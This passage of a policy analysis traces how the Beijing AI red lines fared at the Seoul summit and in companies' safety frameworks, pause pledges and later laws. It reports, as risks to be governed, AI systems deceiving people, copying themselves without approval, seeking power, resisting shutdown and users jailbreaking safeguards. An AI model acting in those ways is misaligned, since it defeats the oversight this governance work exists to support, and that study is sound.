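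In the biological example, a gate at a score of 60 would keep the model that scored 72 off the market until its developer showed it was safe. This is stricter than a threshold that only calls for extra filters, and very close to what the scientists wanted from regulators.

Other items on the list were government testing early in a model's training, official standards for how often a system may fail or surprise people, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The list also includes a debate about open-source models, worries about elections, and the need for everyone to share in AI's benefits. It does not rank the items or show which governments supported each one. The summaries of the second day's roundtables in another UK government document, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), cover elections, skills, public services and the planned scientific review, but do not mention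 gates, thresholds or a pause.

Still, the participants had agreed to come back to these policies, and Seoul was their first chance.

### The Beijing red lines in the ministers' session

By the time governments met in Seoul, the scientists had a specific list of limits, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI presented it to the ministers. Concordia AI, one of ten academic and civil society organisations at the summit, later published his remarks.

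Tse argued that because nobody could predict how AI would develop, governments should take three kinds of precaution. First, they should together define specific red lines, starting from the concerns in the Bletchley Declaration and the five lines agreed in Beijing. He mentioned two of those five, deception and autonomous replication. Second, they should keep testing for early warning signs, through a network that covered every centre of frontier development. Third, they should agree in advance what to do if a system crossed a risk threshold.

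Tse cited China to show that such a network was possible. At least one major government-linked think tank and two government-funded laboratories there were already testing for threats such as cyberattacks and jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Several academic laboratories were studying how autonomously models could act and whether people could misuse them in chemistry and biology.

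Tse's version of a red line was milder than what the scientists had signed. He described red lines as risks that the international community might find intolerable, and said that if a system crossed a threshold, governments might require more safety research, assurances and human oversight "until proven safe". The Oxford signatories wanted immediate termination, and the Beijing signatories wanted no system to have certain abilities in the first place. The proposal had therefore softened before any government responded to it, though someone with a few minutes in front of ministers has good reason to ask for something they might accept.

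### What the ministers agreed

The Seoul summit produced separate texts for leaders and ministers, both of which appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. They supported the growth of AI safety institutes and took note of the company commitments, but did not mention thresholds. Only the ministers did, in the statement they issued the next day.

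In paragraph 1.2 of the Ministerial Statement, the ministers recognised that governments had a role in setting up frameworks in their own jurisdictions to manage the risks of frontier AI. They would increasingly promote credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. They also accepted a role, together with companies, academics, civil society and other countries, in identifying thresholds at which the risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations".

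The last three words of that phrase let a developer carry on past the threshold once it has added safeguards. The ministers also listed many things that an assessment might consider: what a model can do and tends to do, how well its safeguards withstand attack, how people might use or misuse it, where they deploy it and how many people it reaches. The list is a sensible description of risk, but two governments could easily test the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

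In paragraph 1.3, the ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, including the means of delivering them. They affirmed the importance of complying with the chemical and biological weapons conventions and with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. States already had these obligations, and the ministers added no duty for AI developers.

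Paragraph 1.4 concerns systems that might escape human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying themselves without permission. The ministers wanted more empirical data on models that can act on their own, but also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such models", partly by working with developers on safeguards such as meaningful human oversight. This is the nearest they came to saying that something must not happen. But "misuse or misalignment" covers almost anything that can go wrong with AI, so nobody could use the sentence to tell whether a particular system was acceptable.

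### The two lists side by side

The table below compares the Beijing red lines with the Ministerial Statement. Replication and self-improvement form a single red line in the Beijing text, but the table lists them separately because only replication appears in the Statement.

| Beijing red line | In the Ministerial Statement | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Yes: replication "without explicit human approval or permission" | Becomes one of several ways to evade oversight; Beijing also required human assistance |
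| Self-improvement | No | "Adaptation" is the nearest word; nothing on building new systems of similar or greater ability |
| Power seeking | No | Evading human oversight is a related danger |
| Assisting weapon development | In part: chemical and biological weapons | No nuclear weapons and no help to states, but production, acquisition, use and delivery come in |
| Cyberattacks | No | The countries at Bletchley had named cybersecurity as a special concern |
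| Deception | Yes: "manipulation and deception" | Covers any evasion of human oversight; Beijing's line concerned hiding the other red lines |

Two of the gaps need some qualification. The ministers' text uses the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", a technical term already used by people who test AI models. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defines it as an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges "in the wild". Adaptation here means coping with unfamiliar problems, not a system making itself more capable. But acquiring resources is part of what the scientists meant by power seeking, so a generous reader could find a trace of that red line in the Seoul text, though the ministers did not state it explicitly.

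The absence of cyberattacks from the ministers' examples is harder to explain. Paragraph 1.2 mentions "attacks", but it means people attacking an AI model's safeguards. Six months earlier, at Bletchley, China, the United States and 26 other countries had named cybersecurity among their main concerns. Governments agreed to less on this danger in Seoul than they had at Bletchley. The ministers did not present their examples as a complete list, so later work on thresholds could have covered cyberattacks, but the text did not require it.

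The ministers narrowed the weapons line by leaving out states, including their own. The Beijing line had applied to any user, whether a terrorist or a defence ministry. But the ministers also widened the line by including the making and delivery of weapons, which may be harder than designing them. The Beijing text concentrates on design, apart from its mention of the conventions.

The ministers also made a more basic change to every limit they kept, turning a rule into a statement of possible risk. The Beijing signatories began each limit with "No AI system should" or a close variant. The ministers instead recognised that severe risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability, wording that does not commit a government to preventing those risks.

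Suppose testers find that a new model can copy itself onto rented servers without human help. The Beijing red lines forbid that ability, so under them the model should not exist. In the Seoul text, ministers recognised that such an ability could pose a severe risk. Under that text, the developer can restrict the model's internet access, argue that the remaining risk is no longer severe, and release it. The release might well be reasonable, but the scientists wanted a regulator to decide whether it was, with the burden of proof on the developer, while the ministers left open who would decide.

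Self-replication was a more remote prospect in 2024 than it is now. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* had reported that four simple agents, built for the study, could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks relevant to replication, though it warned that its tests could not rule out success by near-future systems. The ministers' request for more data was fair at the time, and some has since arrived. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that success rates on its own self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but it had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

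### A plan with a date

In paragraph W3 of the Ministerial Statement, the ministers set out a plan to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds for severe risk and define the capabilities that could cause it. They aimed to develop "proposals for consideration" before the AI summit in France.

That phrase committed the ministers to little. They stated an ambition, which a government can fail to achieve without breaking its word. Before Paris, they planned to develop only proposals for thresholds, and these were for consideration. They did not say who would write the proposals, who would receive them, or whether anyone would have to decide on them. A single joint paper with some suggested numbers would have fulfilled the plan.

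The British government's press release made the result sound stronger, describing it as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". The word "shared" suggests one set of thresholds for all 27 countries and the EU, and the ministers had not used it for thresholds. The next paragraph of the release does qualify this by mentioning an ambition to develop proposals. The release's notes also say that countries had "committed to working with companies" on safeguards against systems that evade oversight, whereas the ministers had only acknowledged the need.

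Press reports went further than the ministers' statement from Seoul, which does not contain the term "red line". The Independent reported that countries would develop an internationally recognised threshold. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* announced in its headline that 27 nations and the EU would set red lines on AI risk, although the article noted that the statement lacked specificity. Some of the later disappointment with the Paris summit may come from comparing it with the headlines from Seoul.

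Some officials, however, did take the plan seriously. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) wrote after the summit that it was working with industry, academics and international partners "to flesh out specific thresholds". It also wrote of defining "the red lines" and agreeing how to respond when a model approached or crossed them. The institute used "thresholds" and "red lines" almost interchangeably, but it clearly thought that governments still had work to do.

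Outside analysts paid the plan less attention. *The AI Seoul Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before France had set an official agenda for the next summit, judged that Seoul had produced at least two substantive outcomes. It described the growing number of AI safety institutes and the agreement among ten countries and the EU that these institutes should cooperate, but did not mention thresholds.

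The plan still deserves the fifth level of uptake, a promise of further work by a date, because the ministers described a product and a deadline. Outsiders could therefore check in February 2025 whether the proposals existed. A stricter judge could put the plan at the fourth level, because the ministers stated an ambition, which is weaker than a promise. Weapons, deception and replication reach the fifth level, since the ministers had named them as the kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. Cyberattacks, power seeking and self-improvement reach only the second level in Seoul, where they came up in the session because Tse cited the Bletchley concerns and the Beijing list as a whole.

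The ministers in Seoul took up less of the scientists' proposed enforcement than of their list of dangers. The Ministerial Statement contains no requirement to register models, no condition on market access, no duty to shut a system down and no burden of proof on developers, although the chair's record at Bletchley had included several of these ideas or versions of them. Of the policies that participants had agreed to discuss again, thresholds reappeared in Seoul without the gates. The proposal to put voluntary commitments on a legal footing became a general recognition that governments should establish frameworks. The ministers' text omitted both the presumption that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise and the suggestion of a pause.

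This record partly supports the view that the early summits were receptive. In just over six months, the idea of a capability threshold moved from a suggestion in the British chair's summary to a plan that 27 countries and the EU endorsed, which is quick for diplomacy. Critics who think policymakers adopted "AI safety" only as a convenient phrase have trouble explaining that speed, or why ministers gave themselves a deadline. However, the thresholds governments endorsed permit development to continue with safeguards, and governments did not move towards a prohibition in any text from either summit.

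### Who signed, and who did not

The Ministerial Statement has nearly the same signatories as the Bletchley Declaration. Mexico and New Zealand were added, while Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign again, though Ireland is indirectly connected through the EU, which signed. France and India, the hosts of the next two summits, both signed, so neither could later say that it had inherited a plan made by others.

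China was the most important country missing from the Seoul agreements. The UK government confirmed that Chinese officials, academics, companies and civil society groups took part in Seoul in person, and that China joined the ministers' discussion of AI safety. *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported the same day that China attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreements. According to CSIS, the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' part of the summit, as at Bletchley, so it could not have joined the leaders' declaration.

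None of these accounts gives China's reasons. China might have objected to the content, to its exclusion from the leaders' session, or to a drafting process led by two American allies. Its delegation may also have lacked the authority to sign. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm and loss of control, so the subject alone was probably not the obstacle.

At Bletchley and Seoul, governments named the dangers behind four of the five Beijing red lines, although they named cyberattacks only at Bletchley, before the list existed. China joined the Bletchley text but not the more specific Seoul one, so the first government plan for thresholds began without one of the two countries that mattered most to it. This is awkward for the scientists, whose main achievement was to get leading researchers from China and the West to sign the same list.

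### Did the scientists shape the wording?

The Seoul text came ten weeks after the Beijing statement and resembles parts of it. Supporters of the scientists could reasonably take this as a sign that ministers had listened, but it is not proof, because several governments had been writing about the same dangers since the autumn of 2023 and the ministers' drafters could have taken their language from those documents.

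In October 2023, the G7 issued a voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. All seven countries later signed the Ministerial Statement, and the leaders in Seoul endorsed the code. Under the code, developers should pay attention to ways AI could help non-state actors obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves or train other models.

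The US government had similar language in an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order defined a class of powerful models partly by their potential for "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Developers had to report the results of tests for, among other things, help to non-state actors with biological weapons and "self-replication or propagation". This is closer to paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul text than anything in the G7 code. (The order itself is no longer in force. It was one of those that President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.)

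Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, also had its own list. A UK government report on the AI Safety Institute's work describes tests of whether systems can "autonomously replicate, deceive humans and create more powerful AI models". The institute was also testing chemical, biological and cyber capabilities. The trade association techUK (2024) summarised this programme on 6 February, more than a month before the scientists met in Beijing.

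The next table shows which dangers each list covers.

| Danger | G7 code, Oct 2023 | US order, Oct 2023 | UK institute, Feb 2024 | Beijing, Mar 2024 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-replication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deceiving people or overseers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Without explicit human approval" | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
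| Building or training other models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power seeking | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Most of the overlap between the Beijing and Seoul statements is therefore weak evidence that the scientists influenced the ministers. A British or American official who had never read the Beijing statement could have drawn weapons, deception and replication from documents they already had. The ministers' emphasis on non-state actors also suggests other sources, because it appears in the American order and the G7 code but not in the Beijing list. Power seeking is the one danger that only the scientists had listed, and the ministers left it out.

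The best evidence for influence is the shared phrase "without explicit human approval". The Beijing signatories wanted no system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and the ministers wrote of replication "without explicit human approval or permission". None of the earlier government lists attaches this condition to replication. The ministers' sentence seems to join the evaluators' term, "autonomous replication and adaptation", to the scientists' condition. The phrase is ordinary enough that an official might have arrived at it independently, but the match makes it somewhat more likely than not that the Beijing statement reached whoever wrote paragraph 1.4.

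The scientists' limits may have reached governments through the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) came out in time for Seoul, and the ministers took note of it in their statement. Bengio had convened the scientists' dialogues with Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who were senior advisers to the review. Yi Zeng represented China on the advisory panel, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. The report's chapter on loss of control mentions the capabilities a system would need to "autonomously replicate and adapt", along with persuasion, automating AI research and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

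But the review is unlikely to be the only source. Its discussion of replication does not include the condition about human approval. Tse also told the ministers that its section on the misuse of science covered only biology and should include chemistry, yet the ministers named chemical weapons. The review is also far more cautious in tone than the Beijing statement, even though many of the same people worked on both.

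Bengio and the other contributors reported that experts broadly agreed existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control. Experts disagreed about future systems, with some finding loss of control implausible and others likely. Mathematical models suggested that many goal-directed systems would seek power or resist being switched off, but most of these models assumed that a system's goal was random, whereas developers can influence that goal. A minister who had read this chapter would have had good grounds for calling loss of control a possible severe risk and for wanting more data, but would have found it harder to cite the chapter in support of an immediate ban. If the scientists influenced the Seoul text through the review, they may also have contributed to its caution.

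The ministers' wording is less likely to have come from Tse's speech. He did mention deception and autonomous replication, the two Beijing red lines that appear almost intact in their text, and the ministers said they based it on that day's discussion. But diplomats normally settle this kind of statement before ministers meet, and 27 governments could hardly have agreed new wording on replication between his remarks and that evening's press releases. He may have picked those examples because he knew, or guessed, that governments had already accepted them.

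The drafting records could settle most of this. The British and Korean officials who prepared the statement should have the dated drafts and the delegations' comments on them. If the condition about human approval appears in a draft from before 11 March 2024, it did not come from the published Beijing statement. If it entered a later draft after a briefing by one of the signatories, the case for influence would be strong. The records would also show whether cyberattacks and self-improvement were ever in the text, and which delegation asked to remove them. That may be the more useful discovery, because it would identify a government that had considered a specific danger and declined to name it. Researchers can request the records under British freedom of information law, but officials may withhold them if disclosure would damage relations with other states. Interviewing the negotiators might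 be quicker.

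## Has leaving the thresholds to companies worked?

The day before ministers in Seoul announced their plan to work on thresholds, 16 companies promised to set their own. Most of them did, and at least one company added substantial safeguards before a release because of its threshold. But the companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds, and several leading developers have since weakened their promises to stop if they cross them.

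### What the companies signed

The first signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Three of its eight numbered paragraphs, II to IV, deal with thresholds.

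Under paragraph II, a company sets the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately reduced. It then checks whether a model has crossed a threshold, or how close it has come. The company can define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards or by how people use the model, but it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The company should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations.

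A company consults the government of the country where it has its headquarters, such as China for Zhipu or France for Mistral, only "as appropriate". The company decides when consultation is appropriate, and no government has a veto.

Under Paragraph III, the company describes how it will choose and apply safeguards, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

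Under Paragraph IV, a company may keep developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model. This is the closest thing to a red line in anything signed at Seoul, and Bengio specifically welcomed it in the UK government's announcement.

In the biological example, the company itself would choose the score of 60 and judge whether its filters were good enough. The company would have to keep its promise to stop only if it concluded that no filters would be good enough.

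Paragraph VIII is the main provision for outside scrutiny. Companies must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public help to assess their models' risks, their frameworks and whether the companies follow those frameworks. A company that involves no outsiders can therefore comply by saying so. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops if they publicly give their reasons.

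### One threshold in practice

Anthropic has left an unusually full public record of how it used a threshold. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023, before the Seoul summit. In the 2025 version, a model would reach one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached this threshold or if the company could not establish that the model was far enough below it.

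That second condition mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company wrote in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had not determined whether the model needed the stronger safeguards. It had ruled out that need for its previous model, but Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the stand-in tasks used to test for weapons-related skills, so Anthropic released it with the safeguards on.

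The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers as they pass and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around them. It concentrated on stopping anyone from extracting long sequences of practical help and did not try to block isolated facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying a very large file would take a thief long enough for someone to notice.

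Anthropic was unsure, so it chose caution and released the model with safeguards, which is how a threshold is supposed to work. Under the Beijing red line on weapons, the company would also have had to convince a regulator that the safeguarded model did not substantially help anyone design such weapons.

The company controlled the security standard as well as the threshold, and could change the standard without outside agreement. On 14 May 2025, the month of the release, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may well be right.

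In June 2026 Anthropic faced a harder decision about its second threshold, which was for models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the first threshold but judged that it had not crossed the second. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

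Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. It released Fable 5 to everyone but at first blocked almost all biology questions, as it later wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

Two weeks before the release, Anthropic redefined the second threshold. In 2025, a model would have crossed it if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses it only if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The company says the May revision better reflects the threat it is worried about.

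Someone applying the 2025 wording to Mythos 5 could easily have concluded that it had crossed the threshold. No published evidence shows that Anthropic changed the definition to keep the model below the threshold, and the newer wording is arguably more precise. But the company both wrote the definition and judged whether the model met it, so outsiders have to trust its motives.

Crossing the second threshold would not have stopped the release. If that happens, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and send policymakers recommendations on detecting the threat. In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same two judgements about the next version, the second "with some uncertainty", and released it with the same biological safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of that decision, found no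 automated test for the second threshold dated after late May.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its June release, using export controls and citing national security.

### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from around the time of the Paris summit, names at least eleven companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, although one of them, xAI, had published only a draft. The eleventh, the coding company Magic, signed later. That is a respectable result for a voluntary promise with a nine-month deadline.

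Progress then almost stopped. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that by December 2025 four more companies had signed, bringing the total to 20, but only 12 had published a framework. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records additions to the list on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The four new signatories were Magic, the chip-maker NVIDIA, and two Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax.

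*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review from the French non-profit SaferAI, names six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It does not mention IBM or Samsung, which are also missing from METR's list of twelve. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish one.

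All three Chinese signatories are among the companies without a framework. This weakens one of the best arguments for the Commitments, that they brought Chinese and Western developers under one text, because only companies based outside China have carried it out. Two other large Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed. The institute's reviewers criticised Zhipu for leaving the most serious risks entirely to government guidance. A Chinese company might reply that its government regulates AI directly, so a voluntary policy matters less there than in the United States.

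Some of the published frameworks also lack what the companies promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, so a framework without a capability threshold does not necessarily break the promise.

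The companies went further than the ministers in Seoul on some dangers. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover cyberattacks or malicious software, which the ministers had left out of their examples. Six cover AI systems that automate AI research, which is close to the Beijing red line on self-improvement.

Self-replication has fared worse. METR lists only Magic as treating it as a separate danger, though OpenAI tracks it under a broader heading. Anthropic originally had a threshold for it, but replaced this with a "checkpoint" in October 2024. A model that reached the checkpoint would undergo more tests but would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify them.

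A company can publish a framework without following it. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) compared leading developers. Two companies reported that they had put most of their policies into operation, and one was still doing so. The institute could not tell how far two others had got.

### How specific the thresholds are

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from what companies have chosen to write down.

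The totals call for some caution, and the individual findings are more useful than the ranking. The reviewers measured a young industry against an ideal that they describe as aspirational, and they graded what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds. Many used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help counts as meaningful. No company scored above 10 per cent for measurable safeguard targets, such as the maximum share of attempts to bypass a safeguard that may succeed. OpenAI did better with its threshold for AI self-improvement. A model would reach it by letting the company make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for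 several months.

Companies agree most about the danger of biological and chemical weapons, but their thresholds for these weapons still differ in important ways. The table compares five of these thresholds as they stood in December 2025, using METR's collection.

| Company | Who would get the help | What the help is for | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining a weapon and using it | None |
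| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Causing additional severe harm | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | People with low or moderate skill | Known weapons of medium impact | Whether the model "uniquely" enables it |
| Microsoft | People with a medium level of skill | Developing and delivering a known weapon | None |

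OpenAI and Meta could each apply their own rules honestly and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose a new model helps a novice considerably, but three rival models already do the same. The new model reaches OpenAI's threshold, because the rivals did not exist in 2021 and so do not count under OpenAI's definition. It probably does not reach Meta's threshold, because it adds nothing unique.

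When the companies signed the Commitments, Yi Zeng, a supporter who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, said thresholds needed to be interoperable across companies and countries. Another supporter, Ben Garfinkel, director of the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Commitments to speed up the development of shared standards and help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. Companies now largely agree on which dangers to test for, but the public still cannot compare their test results.

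By July 2026, five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute still found that the documents had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides. The institute's panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-minus, OpenAI's a C-plus and Google DeepMind's a C. This assessment is not fully independent of the earlier review, because SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the evidence. Two of the seven panellists, Russell and Yi Zeng, had also signed the scientists' call for red lines.

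### What happened to the promise to stop

xAI's record is the most troubling. Its draft framework of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company's Grok 4 model, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability. The final framework came out in August without them. xAI had also promised to share its test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them.

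xAI did not clearly explain the change, though it may have had technical reasons for it, and a draft is not a commitment. The final version also says the company "may" do several things that the draft said it would do, such as notify law enforcement in an emergency.

Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise in version 3.0 of its framework. An earlier threshold for AI that accelerates AI research gave doubling the pace of that research as an example, while the new one gives no figure. The company also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add to the risk competitors' models already posed. But the same revision extended the framework to cover manipulation and misalignment.

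Anthropic made the clearest break on 24 February 2026, days after the New Delhi summit, when it replaced its policy with one that drops the promise to pause on its own if it cannot make a model safe enough. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave four reasons. It had struggled to tell whether models had passed its thresholds. Governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first. It would eventually need some security against the most capable state attackers that no single company could achieve alone. And if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing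 development* quotes one executive, speaking to TIME, who questioned unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The company still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors but cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, it will wait until it can or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will wait until it matches them. Both promises apply only to models that could automate the work of its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Reaching a biological threshold triggers neither promise, although the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

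GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from Garfinkel's centre, points out that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. Still, many people had understood the old policy as a binding promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

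The new policy may break the Seoul promise. Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the Commitments require. The Commitments also let a company change how it meets its promises, but paragraph IV makes no exception for what competitors do. A company's willingness to go ahead with a model it cannot make safe enough, because others are going ahead, is hard to reconcile with that paragraph. Anthropic has not yet gone ahead with such a model, and wrote in February that the situation had not arisen.

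The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. They are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained both thresholds and conditions for halting.

Measuring risk against competitors can lower everyone's standards, even if no company intends it. Suppose several companies have promised to act when a model scores 60 on the biology test, but one releases a model that scores 70 and has weak filters. A second company can argue that its own model, which scores 72, adds very little to the existing danger, and a third can then say the same about a model that scores 75. Each step is small, and each company can truthfully blame the others, but the industry ends up well above the threshold they all promised to act on.

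### What governments have taken back

Governments have begun to require the frameworks by law, and have mostly left the thresholds to the companies.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under the passage of the code that METR reproduces, a company must define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A company whose model scored 72 on a test would therefore need a threshold above 72, but the code does not specify how far above.

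California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and to describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk, but the company chooses the level of capability that should cause concern. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to write and publish frameworks, according to Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute lists a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, among state measures in force or on the way.

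These laws close one of the largest gaps in the Seoul arrangement, because a company covered by them can no longer decline to publish its rules, and regulators can enforce them. But a law that punishes a company for breaking its own rules also gives it a reason to keep them vague. A developer that promises to act at a test score of 60 takes on more legal risk than one that promises to act on "meaningful uplift". Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for legal purposes, so regulators may enforce that framework rather than its more ambitious voluntary policy.

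### Weighing delegation

Leaving the thresholds to companies was faster, as its defenders had argued. Companies had frameworks in place within nine months of the Seoul summit, while the governments' parallel plan had produced no thresholds by the Paris summit. Lawmakers then had working examples to build on, much as Bengio and his co-authors had hoped when they called for company commitments that regulators could learn from. Anthropic also says its own policy led it to develop classifiers. Some other companies have since adopted similar ones.

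Developers have full access to their models, but they still struggle to determine whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so it cannot show that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

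A regulator would have run into the same problem, so simply moving the tests to a government laboratory would not have solved it. The problem makes it more important who gets the benefit of the doubt. In May 2025 Anthropic treated an unclear result as a reason to apply the next level of protection. In June 2026 it treated a different unclear result as falling short of the next threshold, though it still added broad restrictions on biology. Under the scientists' proposals, doubts like these would have counted against the developer.

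Competitive pressure is the more serious objection, and the companies now raise it themselves. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify. No company can arrange that alone. Leaving the thresholds to companies has so far produced safeguards, public documents and a start on legislation, but the promise to stop has proved weakest among the companies most likely to have to keep it.

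The decisive test of self-regulation would come if a company concluded that it could not make a valuable model safe enough. If it stopped while its competitors continued, that would be the best evidence for self-regulation, but waiting for such a case is risky. Before then, independent testers could learn a good deal by applying several companies' biological thresholds to the same models, without knowing what each company had decided. If the testers mostly agreed with one another and with the companies, the thresholds would be measurable enough to enforce.

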